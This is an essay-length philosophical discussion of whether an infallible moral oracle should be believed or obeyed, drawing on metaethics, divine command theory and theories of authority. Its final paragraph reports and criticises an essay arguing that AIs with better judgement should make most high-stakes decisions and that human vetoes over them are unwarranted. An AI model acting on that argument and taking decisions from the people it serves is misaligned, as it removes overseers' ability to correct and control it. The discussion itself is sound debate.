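In *The Moral Void* (2008), Yudkowsky recalls suggesting that job candidates be asked whether they would kill babies if it was inherently the right thing to do. Those who answered no would have to say when else they would refuse to do the right thing, and those who answered yes how right it would need to be, and for how many babies. He then imagines a stone tablet, built into the universe, on which the objective morality is written. If it read "Pain Is Good", he doesn't see why anyone should follow it. He suggests asking what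 you would have liked to find written on it, and perhaps doing that instead.

One commenter on the essay disagreed. If the tablet said that pain was good, the commenter would decide that the intuition that pain is bad was mistaken, because morality means following the tablet. The commenter added that a psychopath could write his own tablet too.

Yudkowsky worries that belief in an outside source of morality lets people switch off their own moral judgement. He cites a 1966 study in which the Israeli psychologist Georges Tamarin gave 1,066 schoolchildren the biblical story of Joshua, whose army killed everyone in Jericho. When Tamarin asked whether Joshua and the Israelites had acted rightly, 66% of the children approved and 26% totally disapproved. Another 168 children read the same story set in ancient China, with a "General Lin" in place of Joshua, and only 7% approved.

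The difference is alarming, but General Lin's story left out the Israelites as well as God, so some children may have approved of Joshua out of national loyalty. Others may have assumed that God had a good reason. They would still have been using their own moral judgement, and making the same guess as a hearer who supposes there must be a plague.

### What does the tablet say?

Yudkowsky mentions people who think the meaning of life is to play games in which everyone can gain, because they believe the universe has a built-in trend towards such games. If they stopped believing the trend had anything to do with morality, they would have no reason to follow it. But they would probably still drag a child off a railway track. Describing a trend doesn't settle what anyone ought to do, so we can always ask why we should follow it.

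This question is harder to ask about a tablet that says what we ought to do. Someone who believes that she ought to kill the child can't sensibly go on to ask whether she ought to. She might mean that love or loyalty could outweigh morality, but then she can ask the tablet what she ought to do when everything is taken into account. If it still says that she should kill the child, and she believes it, she can refuse, as people often refuse to do what they think they should, but she would have to regard her refusal as a mistake.

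Yudkowsky admires the courage of a believer who defies God's will and morality itself to rescue a slave, expecting to be damned for it. Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn makes a similar choice when he decides to go to hell rather than give up Jim, an escaped slave. But we admire Huck partly because he trusted his sympathy over a moral belief that was false, whereas the tablet is stipulated to be true.

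If the oracle describes something without using words like "ought", the hearer can more easily resist, because she can deny that what it has described is morality.

### Bedke's dilemma

Suppose she is a non-naturalist, so she thinks badness is a real but non-natural property. The oracle tells her about a non-natural property that belongs to nearly everything she considers bad, including murder, theft and betrayal, but not to torturing animals. No other non-natural property fits her list better.

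The philosopher Matthew Bedke argues that a non-naturalist has no good way to respond to such a report. He thinks it would be immoral for her to conclude that torturing animals isn't bad after all, because she would have stopped caring about their pain for a reason that has nothing to do with the animals. In a passage quoted in Richard Yetter Chappell's blog post *Ambiguously Normative Testimony* (2019), he compares this to deciding that someone's pain doesn't matter because of their skin colour or how the winds are swirling on Mars. He says such a person's moral views are "objectionably hostage to a peculiar metaphysical fortune".

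Bedke thinks that if she ignores the report instead, she is irrational by her own standards. She says her moral beliefs are about a non-natural property, so she should want to know which acts have it.

Hayward (2019) makes a related charge in *Immoral realism*. We judge people both by their moral beliefs and by what would make them give those beliefs up. Two men may both think that they ought to comfort their partners. One would change his mind if he learned that his partner had been cheating on him for five years, and the other would change his if his partner put on weight. The second man is a worse partner, even if neither thing ever happens.

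The philosopher Derek Parfit, a non-naturalist, held that nothing would matter if there were no non-natural moral truths. Hayward thinks that all non-naturalists are committed to this view, and that it is as bad as Ivan's claim in *The Brothers Karamazov* that everything is permitted if God is dead. Hayward compares both to a baseball fan who says that nothing matters if the Mets lose tonight, and who would be a terrible person if he meant it. If an all-seeing oracle announced that there were no non-natural moral truths, non-naturalists would have to conclude that their partners didn't matter, which Hayward calls a betrayal, as nothing about their partners or their lives together would have changed.

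Non-naturalists can reply that basic moral truths hold necessarily, so the situation could never arise. Hayward answers that someone who would torture a captive unicorn has a brutish character even if unicorns are impossible. Non-naturalists must also admit that their view might be wrong, so they need to plan for changing their minds.

Non-naturalists can also reply that the condition Hayward finds callous is trivial. On their view, "my partner matters" is itself a non-natural truth, so of course she wouldn't matter if there were no such truths. Hayward thinks this assumes what they need to show. He borrows a comparison from the philosopher Shamik Dasgupta, who points out that nobody can call mercury water without showing that it is clear and boils at 100°C. Similarly, non-naturalists can't call a property "mattering" until they have shown that it is the sort of thing our commitments should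 depend on.

### Pain and its badness

Chappell argues in *Why Care About Non-Natural Reasons?* that objections like these misunderstand what non-natural properties are for. Hurting an animal for fun is wrong because of the pain it causes, and pain is a natural thing. On Chappell's account, wrongness "marks" this pain as a reason against the act and is not a further reason itself, so when we say the pain counts against the act, we are attributing a non-natural property to the pain.

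This answers Bedke's comparison with skin colour. A racist thinks that pain makes someone's suffering bad only if that person also has the right skin colour. Non-naturalists think that pain is enough by itself to make a state bad, and that being bad is a non-natural property.

It also partly answers Dasgupta's demand. People can ask whether mercury is water because they can describe mercury without calling it water. According to Chappell, nobody can describe badness directly except by calling it bad. Non-naturalists therefore haven't found a strange property and then named it "badness". But their critics can still doubt that such a property exists, and Chappell doesn't try to settle whether it does.

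It sometimes seems reasonable to care where the non-natural property is. Suppose someone knows all about chicken psychology but isn't sure whether it is wrong to kill a happy chicken painlessly. A chicken's mental life is much less continuous from one moment to the next than a person's, and she doesn't know whether it is continuous enough for survival to matter to the chicken. If an oracle told her that the chicken's kind of continuity had the same non-natural property as her own, she could sensibly stop killing chickens, and it would be odd to criticise her for deferring to a metaphysical fact.

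### Is the oracle talking about badness?

In *Ambiguously Normative Testimony*, Chappell argues that Bedke's puzzle arises because the oracle is probably talking about badness but may be talking about something else, not because of non-naturalism. Chappell recreates the puzzle without any non-natural properties. The oracle rolls a 100-sided die. On any roll from 1 to 99, she will use the letter F to mean "bad", and on a roll of 100 she will use it to mean something different. She then says that everything on the hearer's list of bad things is F, with one exception.

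How the hearer should respond depends on the exception. Suppose that if F means something different, there is one chance in 1,000 that it would fit her list with just this exception. If the exception is torturing animals, and she had given that one chance in a million of not being bad, then in a billion such cases:

- F would mean "bad", and the oracle would be right about the exception, in 990 cases;
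- F would mean something different, and happen to fit, in 10,000 cases.

She should therefore be about 91% sure that the die landed on 100. If the exception is telling a lie to spare someone's feelings, and she already thought there was a 20% chance that such a lie wasn't bad, the first figure rises to 198 million. She should then be almost certain that F means "bad" and change her mind about the lie.

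Chappell's judgements follow this pattern. He would sooner give up non-naturalism than believe that torturing animals is all right. But the oracle could persuade him of prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. He takes this view seriously, though he doesn't accept it. If the oracle said that a non-natural property matched his moral beliefs closely and matched prioritarianism even better, he would conclude that prioritarianism was true.

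However, the calculation leaves a 9% chance that torturing animals isn't bad, which is far more than one in a million. The chance would be even higher if other meanings of F were less likely to fit her list. The more closely the oracle's word matches what she already believes, the harder it is to dismiss the one answer she can't accept.

The oracle that spoke about the child answered a question containing the word "ought", so its answer is more likely to have been about morality. But the hearer can wonder whether it uses "ought" as she does. If it says that someone ought to kill an innocent child, that is some evidence that it doesn't.

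### Conditionals that nobody should use

Enoch, the defender of moral deference, replied to Bedke and Hayward that people can accept a conditional without being ready to draw its conclusion on learning that its condition is met. Someone who thinks that the mind is purely physical accepts that if she has no brain, she has no thoughts. If a surgeon opened her skull and found it empty, she would give up her theory of the mind rather than conclude that she wasn't thinking. The discovery would remove her reason for accepting the conditional, so she could never use the conditional to learn anything. Philosophers call knowledge of such a conditional *junk knowledge*.

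According to Enoch, a non-naturalist can accept, in the same way, that if there are no non-natural properties, nothing is wrong. If the oracle said there were none, she could drop the conditional and keep her belief that cruelty is wrong.

Bedke answers that this works only for moral beliefs that the non-naturalist holds more firmly than her theory. If she is less sure that something is wrong than she is of non-naturalism, she should keep the theory and change her moral view. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that she is 90% sure of non-naturalism, and that her moral beliefs are equally firm whether or not it is true. An oracle she trusts completely then tells her that a certain act does not have the non-natural property of being wrong.

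| Act | Credence before that it is wrong | Credence after that it is wrong | Credence after in non-naturalism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating fish | 60% | 13% | 78% |
| Breaking a promise for a small gain | 99% | 91% | 8% |
| Torturing a baby | 99.9999% | 99.999% | 0.0009% |

Enoch's reply works well in the baby case, because the person who trusts the oracle gives up her theory and hardly changes her moral view. Bedke is right about the fish case, but that person was already unsure whether eating fish was wrong, and it is hard to see what is immoral about becoming less sure because a source she trusts completely has said something relevant.

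The table would look different for someone who agreed with Parfit that nothing could be wrong unless non-naturalism was true. After the oracle's report, she would have to think that none of these acts was wrong. Even before the report, if she was only 90% sure of non-naturalism, she could be at most 90% sure that torturing a baby was wrong. Hayward's charge is a serious objection to her view.

Non-naturalists don't have to follow Parfit. Chappell compares them to people who think that consciousness is non-physical. If those people learned that nothing was non-physical, they would presumably change their theory of consciousness rather than conclude that nobody was conscious. Hayward objects that non-naturalists who would settle for another theory have lost much of their reason for being non-naturalists, since they accept that things could matter without non-natural truths. The objection is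 a good one against people who accept non-naturalism because they think nothing else could make things matter. But others may accept it just because they think it is the best account of what they mean when they call something wrong.

### Should the oracle's report make any difference?

A later version of the charge is about credences instead of conditionals. In the table, the chance that it is all right to torture a baby rises from one in a million to one in 100,000. That is still tiny, but a critic can say it should not have moved at all. Learning that babies couldn't feel anything would be a proper reason to reconsider, but learning about non-natural properties would not.

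This version also threatens other metaethical theories. Suppose a naturalist thinks that wrongness is a cluster of natural properties, much as health is. If an oracle told her that torture lacked this cluster, she would face the same choice between her theory and her belief that torture is wrong.

One attractive proposal is to let moral beliefs count as evidence for or against metaethical theories but never let the theories undermine the firmest moral beliefs. The hearer would then treat the conflict only as evidence against her theory and stay exactly as sure as before that torturing the baby is wrong. But this conflicts with Bayes' rule. If torturing a baby is all right, the act certainly lacks the non-natural property of being wrong. If it is wrong, it lacks that property only if non-naturalism is false, which she thought had a one in ten chance. The oracle's report that the act lacks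 the property is therefore ten times as likely if the act is all right, so unless she was already certain, her odds that it is all right must rise tenfold.

The solution also prevents metaethics from showing that nothing is wrong. Some philosophers would welcome that, but others, who think there may be no moral truths, would say the solution settles the question before anyone has argued about it.

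Golub's *Is There a Good Moral Argument Against Moral Realism?* (2021) defends realists more generally. A *minimal* realist treats claims about moral truth as ordinary moral claims, so "it is a fact that cruelty is wrong" just means that cruelty is wrong. If an oracle told her that there was no such fact, it would only be making the moral claim that cruelty isn't wrong. She could disagree with it about cruelty, but she would have no separate metaphysical claim to worry about. Hayward doubts that this helps, because anyone who thinks moral truths are independent of our judgements must admit that we could be completely wrong about them.

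*Robust* realists think that moral facts are more than this. Golub once suspected that some versions of the charge worked against robust realists, but now thinks they can answer every version if they take a certain view of how to form metaphysical beliefs about morality. One such view, that only moral considerations are evidence for or against those beliefs, would let the robust realist set the oracle's report aside. But a reliable oracle's report that a property doesn't exist certainly looks like evidence that it doesn't.

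### Is it wrong to get the answers so easily?

In *Moral Realism and the Incompletability of Morality*, the philosopher Melis Erdur raises another objection to moral realism, which she describes as the idea that moral questions have correct answers "out there", waiting for us to discover them. She imagines an arrangement that delivers the correct answer whenever someone asks themselves a moral question. She thinks a realist would happily rely on it and stop thinking about morality. Erdur finds this objectionable because she thinks being moral requires people to stay alert to life and to one another.

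Weltman, in *On the Alleged Laziness of Moral Realists*, calls Erdur's arrangement a telegraph from the moral realm. He replies that realism is a view about what makes moral answers true and doesn't justify every way of finding them. For example, it may be wrong to torture people with a new device, but a realist doesn't have to approve of testing the device to find out. If Erdur is right that we should think for ourselves, that is also a moral truth, which the telegraph would confirm if asked.

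Weltman even argues that the telegraph would not help lazy people. Suppose a man asks it whether to lie to Val, intending to do whatever it says without thinking. It would answer that both options are wrong, because he would be acting thoughtlessly either way. The argument is ingenious, but the man could get round it by asking what someone who had thought carefully about Val should do. If the answer was to tell her the truth, he could do that, and Val would be no worse off for his laziness, even if it might be bad for him.

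Erdur's objection applies to relativism as well as realism, as Weltman also points out. Cultural relativists think that moral truth depends on what a society accepts, and a telegraph could report that just as easily. Erdur may not mind, because she rejects both views. In *Both moral realism and relativism are wrong*, she calls stories about where morality comes from "moral shortcuts", and wants people to stand firm in their own human convictions. That is good advice for the hearer with the child, but it would have been terrible advice for the landowner, who stood firm in his conviction that his bondmen were not ready for freedom.

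### If morality depends on our attitudes

If there are no moral truths independent of us, a moral oracle might instead be reporting people's attitudes. On the simplest view of this kind, an act is wrong for someone if she disapproves of it. The oracle would then be reporting the hearer's own feelings, and her horror at the idea of killing the child would give her an excellent reason to reject its verdict. If wrongness depends on what her society disapproves of, the oracle is like a perfect opinion poll. She could accept its report of what other people approve of and still ask why their approval should decide what she does.

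*Ideal-adviser theories* give the oracle more to report. In 1986 the philosopher Peter Railton suggested that what is good for a person is what a fully informed and clear-thinking version of that person would want for them. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and wants a glass of milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. A better-informed Lonnie would want him to drink clear fluids instead, so clear fluids are good for him even though he doesn't want them now.

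Railton's account of Lonnie is about what is good for one person. For moral rightness, he proposed asking what would be rational if everybody's interests counted equally. Michael Smith applied the idea of an adviser to reasons for action generally. On his view, we have reason to do what we would want ourselves to do if we were fully rational, which includes having all the relevant true beliefs and no false ones. The adviser considers the person's actual situation, including their faults. In Smith's example, a squash player is so angry at losing that if he went over to shake hands, he would hit his opponent. A fully rational version of the player would shake hands, but would want the angry player to leave the court.

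Smith expected fully rational people to reach the same desires about what to do in any given situation. If they would not, there is no single moral truth for an oracle to report. The oracle could tell one person that her fully rational self would favour killing the child, tell another that his would oppose it, and be right both times.

An ideal-adviser theory seems to make the oracle less alien, because the oracle would report what the hearer herself would want. If her adviser knows about a plague, its advice comes from a concern for people's lives that she already has. Lonnie likewise already wants to feel better and is mistaken only about how.

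But full information can do more than correct mistakes. Connie Rosati, a philosopher who criticised these theories in the 1990s, pointed out that it might change someone's personality so much that she would have no reason to take the word of her fully informed self, the adviser. Suppose the hearer's adviser has vividly experienced every death in history and is now too numb to mind one more. She wants the child out of the way because the crying is a nuisance. The oracle would be right that a fully informed version of the hearer would want her to kill the child, but it would be strange to conclude that the hearer ought to do it.

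Rosati also doubted that anyone could be fully informed in the way these theories require. To compare all the lives she might lead, an adviser would need to know what each is like for the person living it. But someone who has lived as a diplomat and a gambler can't also know what it is like to have spent her whole life in one village and never wanted to leave. How she judges the lives may also depend on the order in which she experiences them, so there may be no single answer for the oracle to report.

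A defender of ideal advisers could require the hearer to accept the process that produces the adviser. The hearer could then accept learning about plagues but reject being numbed by a million deaths. Rosati similarly suggested that an adviser's view counts only if the hearer, in ordinary good conditions for thinking, would care about what someone in the adviser's position would want.

This seems right for her, but it could also excuse the landowner. Suppose the oracle told him that he would want to free his bondmen if he knew what it was like to be one. He might reply that he doesn't accept this process because living as a bondman would turn him into somebody else. To answer him, we need an objection to numbness that doesn't also apply to sympathy.

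One difference is that we can see what is wrong with numbness without mentioning the child. A numb adviser would also fail to warn the hearer about a fire or care whether her friends were in pain, and the hearer would reject such a person's advice on any subject. The landowner has no similar objection to learning how bondmen live. He trusts people with first-hand knowledge of horses, harvests and debts, and rejects such knowledge only when accepting it would mean losing his bondmen.

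So the hearer can test a report about her adviser before letting it change her values. She can ask the oracle whether the adviser has learned anything about the child that she hasn't, and whether the adviser would still want the child dead if the adviser had learned it without being numbed.

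## Does always being right give a right to be obeyed?

So far the oracle has only answered questions. Suppose it now orders the hearer to kill the child, and says she must obey because it has never been wrong. Apollo made much the same argument to the jurors at Orestes' trial. Even if she came to believe the killing was right, the hearer could still ask what entitles the oracle to order it.

### Knowing what is right and making it right

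In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates meets Euthyphro, who is prosecuting his own father over the death of a labourer. The labourer, who worked for the family, had killed a slave, so the father tied him up, left him in a ditch and sent to Athens to ask a religious adviser what to do. The labourer died before the answer came. Euthyphro is sure that the prosecution is pious, and he eventually says that piety is whatever all the gods love. Socrates asks whether the gods love pious acts because they are pious, or whether the acts are pious because the gods love them.

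Philosophers call this the *Euthyphro dilemma* and now usually state it in terms of God's commands. If God commands certain acts because they are right, he is an excellent guide to a morality that doesn't depend on him. If they are right because God commands them, it seems he could have made cruelty right by commanding it.

Suppose that whenever the ball goes into the net, a football commentator says whether the goal will stand, and has never been wrong. The referee has never been wrong about this either, because a goal stands if the referee says so. The commentator would have been mistaken if they had said the opposite, whereas the referee would have changed the score by doing so.

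A record of right answers, however long, can't show that a source is like the referee. The oracle's prediction of a high tide doesn't cause the tide. If its moral answers are also reports, the killing was right or wrong before the hearer asked. If its answers instead made acts right, its perfect moral record would be neither an achievement nor a sign of wisdom.

### If God commanded something terrible

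Divine command theory says that acts are morally obligatory because God commands them. In *What if God commanded something terrible?*, Morriston (2009) imagines God commanding people to sacrifice randomly chosen ten-year-olds every year in a long and painful ritual. If the theory is true and God could command this, then the sacrifice could be obligatory. Morriston thinks it couldn't be, so defenders of the theory need to answer this objection.

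Many of them reply that a perfectly good God could not command such a thing. They then have to explain what makes God good. If he is good because he follows his own commands, he could make the sacrifice good by commanding it. If being good means resembling God, he is good because he resembles himself, which doesn't rule out any command. If he is good because he is loving, just and merciful, those qualities seem to make anyone who has them good, and would do so even if God did not exist. In that case God meets a standard he did not set, which returns us to the case of the commentator.

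The philosopher Robert Adams changes the theory so that only a loving God's commands create obligations. A God who commanded the sacrifice would not be loving, so nobody would have a duty to obey. But the sacrifice would not be wrong either, because there would be no loving God to forbid it. Adams accepts this about imaginary worlds, but he would drop his theory before he denied that cruelty is wrong in this one, much as Enoch advised non-naturalists to do. He also admires the Purka clan, who apparently changed gods when theirs demanded human sacrifice. Morriston thinks better of Adams for this but still rejects the theory, because intense and prolonged suffering would count against an act in any possible world.

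James Rissler, another philosopher, accepts that people might have to obey, because God's reasons may be beyond human understanding. He thinks that if a man can't help being certain that God has commanded him to torture children, and can conceive that God has some good purpose, he should do it, and everyone else should try to stop him. Morriston imagines such a man, Abe, asking his church for advice. The congregation tells him to see a psychiatrist. They know as well as he does that God is good and sometimes mysterious, and he has told them how certain he feels. The only difference is that he can't shake off the belief, which is no evidence that it is true.

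Morriston finds the appeal to mystery the least promising of these replies and the appeal to God's goodness the most promising, though he doesn't know how to complete it. If we can't be sure that God would never command torture, he asks, how can we be sure that God won't lie? This is a serious problem for people who trust God because he is good. It is less serious for people who trust an oracle because of its record. But that record consists of answers, and a source that always answers truthfully may still give orders for its own purposes, as Apollo did to the people of Cyme.

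### Kierkegaard's Abraham

Søren Kierkegaard's *Fear and Trembling* (1843) suggests that a divine command might override morality without making the commanded act morally right. Kierkegaard wrote the book as an invented author, Johannes de silentio, who says he cannot understand Abraham. Johannes describes the ethical as universal, meaning that it applies to everyone and people can explain their duties to one another.

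Johannes contrasts Abraham with Agamemnon, who sacrificed his daughter Iphigenia so that the Greek fleet could sail to Troy. The Greeks could weep for Agamemnon and still understand him, because he put his duty to them above his duty to her. Abraham can't be explained this way, because killing Isaac would not save a nation or appease an angry god. Johannes says Abraham is a murderer, not a hero of faith, unless there is a "teleological suspension of the ethical", in which a person's duty to God suspends his ethical duties for the sake of a higher end. The suspended duties don't disappear, since Abraham must still love Isaac for the killing to be a sacrifice.

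Johannes knows how dangerous this is. He imagines a man who hears a sermon praising Abraham and goes home to sacrifice his own son, which horrifies the preacher. Morriston quotes a 2006 speech in which Barack Obama said that if churchgoers saw Abraham on a roof with his knife raised, they would call the police, because they do not hear what Abraham hears.

The hearer can't use Kierkegaard's defence of Abraham if she kills the child on the oracle's word. The oracle answered a question about what somebody ought to do, so if its yes is true, the killing is right and she has no need to suspend morality. If the oracle instead told her to set morality aside, its record on moral questions would be no evidence that she should. She could also explain herself to her neighbours by showing them the 1,000 right answers. They might not accept the explanation, but it would put her closer to Agamemnon, who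 also acted on a prophet's word, than to Abraham.

### Why a perfect God might lack authority

Someone could reject divine command theory and still think people have a duty to obey God because he is perfect. Mark Murphy's *An Essay on Divine Authority* (2018, first published 2002) argues that none of the usual arguments for this duty succeeds.

Hadsell explains part of Murphy's reasoning in *Divine authority as divine parenthood*. When a father tells his son to clean his room, the boy ought to do it at least partly because his father has told him to. For God to have practical authority, his commands must make a difference in the same way. If an all-knowing and truthful God tells us that an act is right, we can be sure that it is, but it would have been right anyway. The philosopher Alexander Pruss agrees that knowing best gives God only theoretical authority, and bases the duty to obey God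 on the duty to love him.

It may also be foolish not to accept a perfect God's authority, but having a good reason to accept an authority is different from already being under it. Hadsell retells Murphy's example of a man whose friend has saved his life. Gratitude may require him to give her his baseball cards, and he is ungrateful if he keeps them, but they are not hers until he hands them over. Murphy similarly thinks that we have reason to do what God says and to submit to his authority, but that God has no authority over us until we submit to it.

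Hadsell thinks God has authority over us as our parent, because whoever causes a child to exist has duties to the child and needs authority to carry them out. On this view, God's duty is to make people holy enough for a relationship with him, so cruel commands would fall outside his authority. Swan (2026) replies in *How does God relate to mature rational agents?* that parents may worry about their adult children, advise them and plead with them, but can no longer order them to be home by nine. He points out that in Exodus the Israelites promised to do everything God had said, and that God's dietary laws did not apply to the peoples around them, who had made no such promise.

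The oracle did not create the hearer, and she has promised it nothing. If a whole city swore to obey it, the oath might bind the citizens to pay the taxes it set or keep the holidays it chose. But the citizens could promise away only their own freedom, not the child's life.

### Raz's two conditions

Joseph Raz's theory of practical authority, unlike Murphy's argument, allows superior judgement to create a duty to obey. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz asks how anyone could be justified in subjecting their will to another person's. He answers that authorities can help people do what they already have reason to do. Drivers, for example, have reason to avoid collisions but no reason to prefer driving on the left or the right. Once the law picks a side, obeying it is the best way to avoid collisions.

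Raz's main condition for authority is the *normal justification thesis*. Normally, one person has authority over another if the second is likely to comply better with the reasons that already apply to her by treating the first person's directives as binding than by trying to follow those reasons directly. Authority can therefore vary with the person and the topic. In *The Morality of Freedom*, Raz suggests that an expert pharmacologist may not be subject to the government's authority on drug safety, though most people are.

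Suppose the oracle's orders are as reliable as its answers, which are wrong once in 11,000 times. If the hearer is wrong about 1% of her promises, the oracle would pass Raz's test on promises. If she is wrong about killing innocent people only once in a million times, it would fail the test on that question and have no authority over her there. If it were certainly infallible, it would pass the test on every moral question.

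Raz adds a second condition, which *The Service Conception* calls the *independence condition*. The matter must be one where conforming to the reasons is better than deciding for oneself. An infallible oracle might know which of two suitors would make a woman happier, but choosing her own husband may matter more than choosing the better one. She could ask the oracle for advice and then marry the other man without disobeying anyone.

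This condition helps her much less in the case of the child. If the killing would prevent a plague, other people would die so that she could make up her own mind. If it would be murder, her getting the answer right would matter far more to the child than her deciding for herself. So Raz's theory seems to imply that a certainly infallible oracle could have the authority to order the killing. This is less alarming than it sounds, because if the oracle's orders were as reliable as its answers, it would give the order only if killing the child was right.

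Authority makes more difference when the order is mistaken. Viehoff (2016) notes in *Authority and Expertise* that people under an authority must obey at least some of its mistaken directives. Otherwise they would have to check every order before obeying it, and the authority would be of little use. Raz distinguishes great mistakes from clear ones. If somebody adds up thirty whole numbers and gets a fraction, the mistake may be tiny, but anyone can see it. If the total is out by several thousand, people may have to redo the whole sum to find out.

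Raz leaves open whether clearly mistaken directives bind anyone. If they don't, the hearer could refuse to kill the child, because she can see the mistake without going back over the arguments. The landowner would be wrong to claim the same about freeing his bondmen, because he would have to examine his beliefs about what bondmen do with their freedom.

Raz's critics doubt that someone gains authority over you just because you would do better by obeying them. Hadsell, citing the philosopher Stephen Darwall, imagines a personal trainer whose instructions would transform a man's life if he followed them. He has an excellent reason to sign up, but until he does, she has no authority to order him to exercise. Raz could answer that whether to exercise is the sort of thing a man should decide for himself. That answer would fail if other people's lives depended on his exercising. He might well have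 a duty to exercise then, but he would owe it to the people in danger, and it isn't clear why he would also owe the trainer obedience.

### Is an answer a kind of order?

People can rely on someone completely without obeying them. McMyler points out that a gardener who copies a skilled neighbour's methods isn't obeying the neighbour, who hasn't told anyone to do anything. A driver who takes every turn her satnav indicates, even against her own sense of direction, isn't obeying it either. Obedience means letting another agent settle what one will do. When the oracle only answers questions, relying on it may be more like using the satnav than following a police officer's signals.

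Obeying an order also leaves people free to disagree with it, while believing an answer does not. On Raz's account, people may keep thinking about the reasons that an order replaces, as long as they don't act on them. So a driver can follow a diversion that she is certain is pointless. But someone whom the oracle tells that a child ought to be killed can't believe this while being certain that it is false. McMyler suspects that an expert's word can't exclude reasons for belief in the way that an order excludes reasons for action. A person can choose which reasons to act on, and she can have reasons for that choice, but when she decides what to believe, the only question is whether the claim is true.

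McMyler does see one important similarity. Someone who asks us to trust what they say takes on part of the responsibility for our believing it. Perhaps those who give orders likewise take on part of the responsibility for what others do. An oracle could do this only if it was an agent, because an instrument such as a thermometer can't take responsibility for anything. Apollo claimed to be an agent of this kind when he accepted responsibility for Clytaemestra's death. But offering to take the blame doesn't give anyone a right to obedience. If it did, a gang leader could gain authority by promising to confess.

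### "What makes you boss?"

Philosophers who defend democracy have to explain why the people who know most about politics shouldn't rule. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know more about them. But he would say to an expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He thinks it is a fallacy, which he calls the *expert/boss fallacy*, to conclude that knowing more gives those people authority over the rest.

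In a debate at Cato Unbound (2006), Estlund discussed the economist Bryan Caplan's case for giving more votes to people who know more economics. Some citizens could reasonably doubt that economists or graduates would make better decisions, and Estlund thinks this is enough to stop expertise from justifying rule over them, even if the doubts are wrong. Caplan replied in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that "because I know best", if true, is a much better answer to Estlund's question than "because there are more of us".

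Caplan has a point, since a majority can be wrong and its size doesn't obviously entitle it to anything. But Estlund's case for democracy doesn't depend on the majority's size. He asks whether people could reject a justification without being crazy or vicious, and they could easily reject the oracle's, because nobody can independently check its moral answers. This objection would disappear if every reasonable person came to accept the oracle as a moral expert. Estlund allows that his question may have a satisfactory answer in some cases.

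The philosopher Jason Brennan favours giving more political power to the knowledgeable, but accepts that knowledge alone doesn't entitle anyone to it. In a passage quoted in *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, he says that a nutritionist may not force him onto a diet, even if she knows it would be good for him. Brennan argues instead that incompetent people should not have power over others. This might count against the hearer, who has power over the child and may be a poor judge of how to use that power. If so, she shouldn't decide whether the child dies, but it doesn't follow that the oracle should decide.

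Viehoff has an objection that doesn't depend on what reasonable people could accept. An expert's authority is supposed to make up for other people's unreliability, so it is useless if they are just as unreliable at picking the expert. Suppose a man answers 80% of moral questions correctly and has a 60% chance of picking an infallible oracle over one that is no better than a coin toss. If he obeys the oracle he picks, he can expect to be right 80% of the time (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5), the same as if he relied on his own judgement. His neighbours may also have better reasons to trust a different oracle, in which case no single oracle would have authority over the whole city.

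Viehoff also distinguishes a duty to obey experts from a reason to give them jobs that already carry authority. A city might appoint the oracle as a judge because it knows so much, but its rulings would bind people because it was the judge. If the city had mistakenly appointed somebody else, that person's rulings would bind them instead. Respect for experts doesn't require obedience either. Viehoff suggests that we could show it by listening to them carefully or giving them trophies.

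In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that AIs should eventually make most high-stakes decisions because they may come to have better judgement than people. They would first have to show that they have no hidden aims, are good at philosophy, will revise their values for good reasons, and have made good decisions when less was at stake, such as in running a company. The essay says that advice isn't enough, because giving people a veto over wiser AIs would be like giving a beginner a veto over Magnus Carlsen's chess moves. If the AIs really are better judges, this comparison is an excellent reason to trust their advice, but people who trusted it would hardly ever use their veto. The case for giving AIs the decision therefore depends more on the essay's other claims, that people would be too slow or would ignore good advice, for example about the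 suffering of wild animals. People sometimes have reason to give up a choice in advance, as when a gambler who agrees that he should stop asks a casino to bar him. But people who don't care about wild animals would have little reason to hand over power to AIs that do. The essay also suggests that a say in government may be valuable only for the decisions it produces, which many democrats deny. Its argument supports trusting AIs' advice as far as people can test it, and letting them decide urgent matters on which people already share the goal, but it doesn't show that better judgement would entitle AIs to decide for people who refuse.
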